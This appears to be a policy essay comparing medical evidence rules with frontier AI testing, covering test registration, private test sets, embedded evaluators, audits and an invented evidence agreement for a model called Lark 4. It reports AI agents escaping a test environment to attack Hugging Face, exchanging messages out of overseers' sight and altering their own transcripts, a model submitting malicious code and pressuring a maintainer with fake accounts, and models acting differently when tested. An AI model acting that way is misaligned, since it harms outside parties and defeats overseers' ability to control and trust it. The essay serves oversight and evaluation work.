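The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 trick letters and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials. But an assistant that detects the trick in one version of a letter will probably detect it in most of the others. In the worst case, the testers have learned only as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

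It also assumes that the test resembles real use. Attackers try different tricks rather than picking letters at random, and when one works, they use it repeatedly and tell others. The failure rate could be 0.1% on the testers' letters but 50% on a letter that somebody discovers a week after release.

Kaur adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. All 3,000 results might then depend on whether the model noticed, and more trials of the same kind would add little. Scoring errors matter too, because if the graders miss half the failures, a 0.1% bound on the failures they catch is a 0.2% bound on all failures.

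Even a correct bound may allow many failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an assistant that handles a million such letters would send out 1,000 sets of records. The hospital should therefore count failures after launch too, and agree on the number that would trigger a reassessment of the system. If it expects 20,000 suspicious letters a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20 failures, so the parties could set the trigger well below 20.

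### A fixed question can be the wrong one

Registration stops people from changing the criteria after they see the results, but it cannot make a badly chosen question useful. The maker of the diabetes tablet could register its comparison with a placebo and follow the plan perfectly, and the payer still wouldn't learn how the new tablet compares with the older one.

Reed and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested o3 on virology problems in which the model had to pick one correct answer from several. O3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. O3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

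The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models. Registering it in advance would have committed OpenAI to the less informative test. OpenAI could hardly have known this, because SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out. But the case shows why someone should challenge the plan before the developer registers it.

Official guidance increasingly recommends defining the purpose of an evaluation before choosing the tests. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, starts with defining an evaluation's objectives and then covers choosing tests that meet them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain what they are measuring and why their methods suit the purpose. However, a developer could follow both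 steps and still choose a purpose that a hospital or security agency doesn't care about.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to set the measures and criteria themselves instead of only checking those a company has chosen. This would do more than registration to correct a developer's bias towards convenient questions. It fits well with early advice, provided the developer registers the plan only after answering the advisers' comments.

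### Keeping test questions out of training

Publishing a plan creates a risk that a model will learn the answers to the tests and pass without being any safer. This can happen by accident, when the questions end up among the web pages that a developer collects for training, or deliberately, when the developer trains on them. Drug trials don't have this problem, because reading the protocol doesn't help patients avoid heart attacks.

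Suppose testers publish 300 trick letters and keep another 300 of the same kind private. A new model falls for none of the published letters but for 12 of the private ones. Its failure rate on letters it has never seen is about 4%, and its perfect score on the published set mostly reflects practice. Without the private set, the testers would have reported an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

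The usual reply is that a plan can be binding without being public. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one example question is much less risky than publishing the whole test, and that a developer can redact the most sensitive words, such as the name of a virus. The parties could publish the evidence question, the number of trials and the date, and keep the test items and perhaps the threshold private.

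Outsiders still need a way to confirm that the private plan existed when the parties say it did. One method is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one word would produce a different string, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it hasn't changed. A project raising money on Manifund, a site for funding research and other projects, is developing a tamper-evident record of this kind for claims about AI tests.

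A hash does not prove that the developer lodged only one plan. The developer could lodge 20 plans with different thresholds and later reveal the one that its model happened to meet. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same trick in research and note that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans, while another makes every plan public after a set period. A body that holds private plans for AI developers should at least publish how many plans each company has lodged for each model.

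Private questions can also leak during the test. If testers send them through the developer's service, the developer receives every question and could train its next model on them. The testers can write new questions for each run, or the agreement can forbid the developer to keep the questions. The second option is cheaper, but someone outside the company would need a way to check that the developer had deleted them.

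## Evidence produced by the developer and evaluators inside AI companies

Someone has to look inside a developer's own systems to check most facts about a frontier model, or to confirm that the developer has deleted a set of private test questions. Drug companies also produce much of the evidence on their products, but they need hospitals, doctors and patients, any of whom may notice when something goes wrong. An AI developer can run almost the whole study alone. Since March 2026, a few outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies to provide more outside scrutiny, though only on terms the companies accepted.

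### How sponsorship affects medical research

The best-known work on sponsor bias is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues collected 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding, and pooled the figures where possible. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in sponsored studies.

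| Finding | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.19 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored researchers also drew favourable conclusions more often, and those conclusions matched their results less often. Four papers on harms are too few to show a difference in either direction.

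Yet the sponsored studies looked no worse by the usual measures of quality. Their researchers randomised patients about as well as others did and were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias cannot explain the difference. It more likely comes from decisions those checks don't cover, such as choosing a weak comparator or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may be innocent, because a company that drops weak products early will have more successes among the products it tests. But picking better products would not explain why researchers' conclusions depart from their results.

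If a sponsor's influence comes mostly from choosing the question, using early advice to agree on the comparator and outcome should do more good than checking the calculations afterwards.

### The checks on each kind of company

A drug company needs people outside the company to run a large trial. It has to name the main outcome in a public register. An ethics committee reviews the protocol and can refuse to let the trial start. Hospital doctors treat the patients and record what happens, and a regulator's inspectors can compare the company's data with the hospital files. After launch, registries and insurers hold further data. In Germany, for example, an academic network controls the records on Zolgensma.

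| Check in medicine | Closest counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Public trial register | Registered test plans, which are voluntary and rare |
| Ethics committee | None with the power to stop a test |
| Hospital investigators | Outside evaluators, for some tests |
| Inspections | The EU AI Office's new powers; evaluators inside two companies |
| Outside data on ordinary use | Customers' own records, but no common registry |

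The lack of an equivalent to the hospital investigator in AI testing is probably the most serious gap. When patients collapse during a trial, their doctors know and the hospital has records, whatever the company decides to report. The developer may have the only record of a model behaving dangerously in internal tests.

An AI developer also has forms of control that a drug company lacks. It can withdraw an outsider's access to the model, it builds the environment where many of the tests take place, and it holds most records of how people use the model. If several banks use the model, each can count its own clerks' errors, but only the developer could count errors across all of them.

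The developer also chooses the release date, so it can start selling a model before a potentially unfavorable study ends, while a drug company has to wait for the regulator's approval. The developer can change the model during a study, too. Signatories of the EU code must report important changes to the AI Office, but they don't have to tell the hospital or bank studying the model.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

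In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators similar access to its internal systems, staff and documents to what its employees have, usually in its offices. The closest equivalent in medicine is an inspector who stays on site.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The second reason still seems hard to dispute, because questioning a model will not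 reveal a gap in the company's monitoring.

The first embedded assessment looked for such gaps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and companies increasingly use them to write code and run experiments.

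Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses with only three weeks of one person's time. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider using the public interface would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another less than 24 hours after METR pointed it out.

The pilot was narrow, though. METR's public account does not mention any check of how Anthropic's staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, or any procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a problem. The two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

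### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

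They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, even though a company might well hope the test was to blame, because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to complete in the permitted way.

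This is a small example of agreeing on evidence questions beforehand, and it shows how much the parties' exclusions matter. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the dates, limiting the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May.

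Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up making three visits. During the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent thought and did), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

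That check is worth copying because a developer can mislead an evaluator without falsifying anything, by choosing which records to hand over. Tracing a random sample shows whether much is missing. But OpenAI also supplied the archive of messages, so the investigators could not have detected anything absent from both collections. They write that the extra visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to rely on its first selection.

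The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly either, so they had to ask for data. They did speak to nine researchers at some length.

Three people working for six days have at most 18 working days between them, so they would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts per day. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that some of the agents in the attack were running on. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using another company's model for at least part of the work would have been better, if OpenAI's security rules could have allowed it.

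Another difficulty is that AI agents can alter the record of their own actions, as they had in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments, but they may have missed subtler alterations. This problem has no parallel in medicine, where record-keepers may be careless or dishonest but the drug cannot change the records.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. Readers know these terms, which is more than outsiders learn about most advice on medicines.

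Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators' 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the public received two separate accounts of the incident, and neither was an audit of the other.

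### Two accounts of one British test

In another incident that July, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute controlled the test environment, and Anthropic had only supplied the model. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

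The test conditions were deliberate. OpenAI, whose models the institute tested in a similar way, explains that internet access let the agents find their own tools and work more like real attackers, and that turning off the safeguards revealed the models' underlying abilities.

The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. The institute had built the scenario, so it could replay it and change one fact at a time. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When testers questioned the model separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so this improvement may not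 carry over to real work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic trained the model and holds the training records, so it can investigate the cause of the behaviour much better than AISI can. AISI can show what the model does when the facts of the scenario change, but without access to the training process it can only guess at the cause.

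The institute had an interest in defending its decision to leave the internet on, and Anthropic in defending its model. Anthropic could have blamed the unusual test conditions, so its harsh description of its own product is more believable than praise would have been. The institute found that the model attacked even when it had identified the target as real. This finding shifts attention from the test to the model, so there is reason to want Anthropic's agreement before relying on it. Two accounts from parties with opposing interests are more useful than two from the same party, and an agreement on evidence could include a request for both.

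### What the companies promised and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

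| Start | Company | Evaluators | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 1 from METR | 3 weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | 2 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 6 days | The attack on Hugging Face |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | 6 from METR | Ongoing, as pledged | Risk assessments |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | 6 from Apollo Research | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
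| November 2026 | OpenAI | A team from Transluce | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the October arrangement and promised that METR would publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to be experts in how tests can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In the same article, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

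OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they do it when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Evaluators had rarely been able to examine a developer's tests from the inside, and doing so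 may be more useful than running another test of their own.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed credible partners doing valuable work that nobody had forced on the company, but found that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

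The critics have the stronger argument. Apollo itself calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and says the access is limited. A six-week review can still be very good, but the company will keep changing its models after the review ends.

### Terms to agree before the evaluators arrive

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to settle the terms before an assessment begins. Evaluators should have access to whatever the developer's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers can see. The developer should grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluators. This rule would have helped at OpenAI, where the investigators had to work out during their visits which records they needed.

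To protect their independence, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on their findings. They might also have to wait before joining the company they assessed or one of its competitors. The agreement would also protect evaluators from legal action over testing within the agreed scope, since evaluators who fear a lawsuit may test less or soften their reports.

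Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months and to keep editorial control over it. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest. The terms at OpenAI in August were less strict and let the company remove almost anything not already public.

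Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if companies published the good assessments and stopped the bad ones, the published record would be distorted, as it is when drug trials go unpublished. They rightly conclude that the priority is to guarantee that developers cannot block the findings.

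Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would report serious findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person did too little, the matter would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government authority as a last resort, though they doubt that companies will accept this while assessments remain voluntary.

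In their view, all of this should apply continuously, because findings go out of date as the company changes its systems. Where that isn't yet possible, the parties could agree on events that start a new review (in effect, trigger thresholds), such as a large increase in a model's abilities or the failure of a safeguard. But many such events are visible only inside the company, so the evaluators would depend on the developer to report them.

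Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different way to set the agenda, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors detect 95% of serious misbehaviour by its agents. Evaluators could stage 400 incidents and count the alarms. If the monitors caught only 340, or 85%, the result would clearly contradict the claim. This makes it hard for a company to stay vague. But the developer still decides what to claim, so it could avoid a subject by making no claim about it. Other decision-makers would need a way to add claims they want tested.

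Most of these proposals concern what happens inside the company, but the same access could serve other purposes. Charnock and colleagues already envisage evaluators monitoring outside use of a model for signs of misbehaviour. If a health ministry wanted to know how often a model gives bad advice to people with chest pain, evaluators on site could select 2,000 of these people's conversations at random, remove personal details and have doctors grade them. The ministry would learn the rate without the conversations leaving the company. This is probably the nearest practical substitute for an independent registry, although users would need to know about it and strict privacy rules would have to apply.

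### Audits and the Illinois law

Regular audits would go further than a pilot. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against company policies, regulations and the best work in the industry. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company rather than a single model, because even a model that is never released can cause harm.

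Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

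Even a good audit today cannot rule out that a determined company has fooled the auditors. Drug regulators cannot rule out deception either, but to fake a trial, a company would have to deceive or recruit staff at many hospitals.

Two features of the scheme would suit an agreement on evidence particularly well. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them no longer held, for example after a change to the model. This is more practical than relying on promised reviews, which NICE often did not carry out. Auditors could also write one full report for the board, and sometimes a regulator, and a shorter version for the public. Several decision-makers would then rely on the same work, each seeing as much detail as was safe to share with them.

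An Illinois law, SB 315, will soon require large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that this is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such companies, and that the audits start in 2028.

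The law is a considerable change, because a developer will no longer be able to skip scrutiny in a year when it would be inconvenient. But as Charnock and colleagues quote it, the law requires audits of compliance with its own requirements. An auditor could presumably report that a developer had ignored its published framework, but would have less to say about a framework that was too weak. The EU code has the same gap, because developers write their own thresholds. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives it a chance to pick a lenient one.

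### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Developers have to vet evaluators, set up secure workspaces and spare busy staff to answer questions. Money may be the smaller part of the burden on them. The investigators at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of computing, at the company's expense, but OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If embedded evaluators prevented even one such incident, they would probably pay for themselves. The demand on evaluators is harder to dismiss. Few organisations can do this work, and placing six people at each of eight developers would take 48 specialists away from other testing. Standard contracts and shared methods would save some of their time but wouldn't increase the number of experts.

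Developers may reasonably worry that evaluators working in their offices will overhear trade secrets. They can reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to use company devices, limiting what they take away and keeping them apart from unrelated projects. Bank inspectors work under similar rules. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor may pose less risk than an employee who can move there directly.

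Lawyers have a related fear that an evaluator's report could be used as evidence against the company. A federal court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, only companies that choose to be open take this risk. That is a good reason to make assessments compulsory for everyone rather than abandon them.

The most troubling problem is that evaluators depend on the developer. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, and that on the same day it had promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. It later emerged that the White House had asked companies to hold models back from Britain, so the decision may not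 have been entirely Anthropic's, but the institute could do nothing about it in either case.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

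In METR's defense, it takes no payment for these assessments and has published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with a connection to a frontier developer would leave hardly anyone qualified. They suggest disclosing conflicts, rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review the findings. Those measures seem adequate for personal ties.

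They do not address the point about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. It also requires at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the owner cannot remove them after a critical report. An evaluator who needs to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if the company does not pay them.

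Illinois removes part of that problem, since a developer will have to retain an auditor every year, but it could still switch auditors after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and an oversight body like the one for auditors of American listed companies. They also call for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be a fund that all large developers pay into, with someone else assigning the auditors.

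## A sample evidence agreement for a frontier model

The draft agreement below is for Lark 4, a general-purpose model from a developer called Larkfield. The model, the developer and every number about Lark 4 are invented for illustration. The structure comes from HTA, where assessors have already had to plan for products that change after launch.

### Assessing a product throughout its life

*What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* notes that a full HTA can take months or years and often happens only once, after a regulator's approval. A task force of Health Technology Assessment International, a society of HTA bodies, companies and academics, has proposed an alternative called lifecycle HTA. *Lifecycle HTA* (Pichler, Boysen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a planned sequence of assessments for when the evidence, the product or its setting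 may change enough to matter. The paper mentions AI in health care as an extreme case, because the AI can change constantly.

Assessors first define the decision problem: who has to decide what. They then put the necessary assessments in order and set criteria for when to carry out each one. The task force's companion paper, *An operationalization framework for lifecycle health technology assessment* (2024), applies these steps to products that manufacturers keep modifying. After each modification, assessors ask whether the change is large enough to review, when the review should start, how much evidence the review needs and who can supply it.

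Assessors agree on trigger thresholds when they first assess the product, so that they don't have to review everything later. Each important outcome gets two thresholds, one for worsening and one for improvement. The task force gives the example of new software for a surgical robot but includes no numbers. If 5% of patients had complications at the first assessment, the thresholds might be 3% and 7%. A rise to 5.5% would not alert the assessors, but a rise to 8% would. They would then ask whether a new assessment could change anyone's decision and, if so, examine only what had changed.

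The framework is a sensible planning aid, but the task force based it on discussion, literature and its members' experience, and has not shown that it leads to better decisions. The task force acknowledges that HTA bodies can rarely force anyone to produce evidence after launch, and suggests tying the later assessment to payment or access. France's HAS does this in its early access scheme, where a company has to renew its authorisation every year and pay money back if the medicine adds less than HAS first assumed. An AI agreement needs equally automatic consequences.

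### Two evidence objectives for Lark 4

The Lark 4 agreement has to inform two decisions. Businesses must decide whether to let Lark 4's agents take irreversible steps, such as deleting files or paying invoices, without a person's approval. Larkfield must decide whether to offer the model's hacking abilities to everyone or only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. The parties file the plan with an independent body before Larkfield tests any version of the model.

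| | Harmful actions by agents | Help for novice attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Work tasks in which an agent can change files, send messages or spend money | Adults who can program but have no security training |
| System version | Lark 4.0 with its standard instructions and safeguards | The same |
| Comparator | Lark 3, the previous model | The best model that anyone can download free |
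| Outcome | Serious harmful actions per 100,000 tasks | Share of people who take over a sealed practice network within ten hours |
| Threshold | At most 10, and at most 1.5 times Lark 3's rate | At most 10 percentage points above the free model |
| Data holder | A university group working inside Larkfield | An independent laboratory |
| Deadline | Six months after release | Two weeks before release, and again six months after it |
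| If the answer is late | Agents need approval for irreversible steps until it arrives | Only checked professionals get the hacking abilities until it arrives |
| If the answer is bad | Agents need approval until a new study passes, and customers get partial refunds | Only checked professionals get the abilities until a new trial passes |

An answer passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the threshold. Otherwise Larkfield could pass by running a study too small to find anything.

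A harmful action counts as serious if the customer did not authorise it and it destroys data beyond recovery, exposes private records, costs someone at least $1,000 or breaks into another system. Two reviewers who don't know which model did the work must agree that the action is serious. Customers with the hardest work would probably switch to Lark 4 first, which could make it look worse than it is. Larkfield therefore gives consenting customers a discount and assigns their tasks to Lark 3 or Lark 4 at random. The university group samples 200,000 tasks per model each month for five months.

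Suppose the group finds 60 serious harmful actions in Lark 4's million tasks and 80 in Lark 3's. Lark 4's rate is 6 per 100,000 (interval 4.6 to 7.7), and the ratio of its rate to Lark 3's is 0.75 (interval 0.54 to 1.05). Lark 4 meets both criteria. The fixed limit of 10 per 100,000 prevents gradual upward drift in the rate from one model to the next.

The reviewers can't read two million records, so software from another developer flags suspicious ones for them. The group hides staged incidents among the records to estimate what share of incidents the software misses, and corrects the incident count accordingly.

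Larkfield's own records are not enough for this study. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that the company running a model knows how much people use it, while the maker of an application receives the data on what its users do. Larkfield might see that an agent deleted a folder without knowing whether the hospital had a backup, so customers in the study must report what happened next. The paper also warns that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor when the incentives are wrong. Larkfield therefore pays for both studies before release, and the researchers keep the money whatever they find, even if Larkfield retires the model.

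The second objective needs a trial with 1,200 volunteers, of whom 400 use Lark 4, 400 use the free model and 400 use no AI. If 24% succeed with Lark 4 and 20% with the free model, the difference is 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to 9.7, and Lark 4 barely passes. The trial needs the group without AI because free models keep improving, so a comparison with them alone could hide a growing danger.

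People will find and share ways around the safeguards after release, so the laboratory repeats the trial with new volunteers, who can use any method that has become public by then.

Between release and the final report, trigger thresholds provide a warning. At the expected rate of 6 per 100,000, the university group should find about 12 serious actions per month in Lark 4's tasks. All the parties receive an alert if the group finds 20 or more in a month, or four or fewer. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled, the group would have about an 82% chance of noticing within a month. A very low count might mean that businesses could safely drop some approvals, or that the screening software had stopped working. The group would therefore first check whether the software still found the staged incidents.

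### What each decision-maker can use

| Decision-maker | What the shared data answer | What needs a separate study |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Whether Lark 4 helps beginners more than free tools do, and how often its agents break into systems | What skilled attackers can do with it, including against classified systems |
| EU AI Office | Whether Larkfield's argument for the model's safety still holds on these two subjects | Biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
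| Hospital or bank | How often agents cause serious harm across many customers | Whether Lark 4 does the organisation's own work better than its staff and current software |

The hospital or bank probably gains most from sharing. A bank that gives 50,000 tasks a year to Lark 4 should expect about three serious incidents, and if it had six the next year, it could not tell a real decline in performance from bad luck. The shared data give a much more precise estimate of the general rate, but they are less informative about banks in particular. If 100,000 of the sampled tasks came from banks and six went wrong, the interval for banks would run from about 2 to 13 per 100,000, so their true rate could be above the agreed limit.

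Other evidence needs depend too much on local conditions for any shared study to meet them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that checks at the developer can catch dangers early, but the developer doesn't always know a customer's regulations, contracts or approval procedures. For example, an agent that emails a test result to a patient's relative may be acting properly in one hospital but breaking the rules in another.

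At a rate of 6 per 100,000, the bank might let agents pay small invoices by themselves while the hospital keeps a person in charge of every prescription. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no single organisation controls frontier AI from the model to its use, and proposes a published register of decisions for every release. If each party to the Lark 4 agreement recorded its decision and the evidence behind it, outsiders could see whether the evidence had influenced any of those decisions.

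### An update halfway through

Ten weeks after release, Larkfield replaces Lark 4.0 with Lark 4.1, which can work overnight and use more of a customer's software. Under the agreement, a new count starts whenever Larkfield retrains the model, gives agents new tools or permissions, or weakens a safeguard. Lark 4.1 involves two of these changes, so the university group ends the count for 4.0 at 500,000 tasks and starts one for 4.1.

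The separate counts matter because a combined rate can hide a change between versions. Here the group finds 30 serious actions in 500,000 tasks with Lark 4.0 and 50 in the next 500,000 with Lark 4.1. The combined rate is 8 per 100,000 with an upper limit of 9.96, just within the threshold of 10. Lark 4.1 alone has a rate of 10 and an upper limit of about 13, so it fails. The parties would probably find out before the final report, since about 20 serious actions a month is enough to set off an alert.

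Larkfield then has to restore approvals for irreversible steps. It can also move customers back to Lark 4.0 while it looks for the cause. Doctors don't have this option with a gene therapy, which can't be undone once given.

The deadline for Lark 4.0 stays the same, and Lark 4.1 has its own deadline six months after the update. If an update reset the original deadline, Larkfield could put off its answer indefinitely by updating the model every few months.

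The task force recommends reassessing only what has changed, and Lark 4.1 has the same safeguards against hacking requests as the previous version. The laboratory therefore runs a fixed set of attacks on both versions and repeats the volunteer trial only if noticeably more attacks succeed on Lark 4.1.

### Harms that nobody thought to ask about

Evidence objectives direct attention to known dangers, but a new technology's worst effects may be ones not yet known. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites a version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

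The agreement can set aside part of the budget for open-ended review. Each month, reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen records and report anything that worries them. Customers and outside researchers can also report problems, and any party can propose a new question, which the others must answer within a month. Random reading works well for common problems. If a problem occurs in one task in 1,000, the first month's sample has about an 86% chance of including at least one example. For a problem that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is only 2%.

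Some harms will not appear in task records. For example, if junior accountants never learn to find errors because agents do it for them, every task may still look fine. Stein and colleagues suggest combining records of use with surveys and economic statistics. This would help but might take years. The agreement also starts too late to address dangers that arise during internal testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

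### Harms too severe to study after release

The draft leaves out biological weapons, because someone has to settle that question before release.

For dangers that are serious but not catastrophic, a gradual release can limit the damage while the parties collect evidence. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual, gated and hosted access among a developer's choices. Larkfield could give 500 vetted professionals access to the hacking abilities first, then 10,000, and only then everyone. The parties could also count near misses, such as when the safeguards block a request for help with an attack, without waiting for an attack to succeed.

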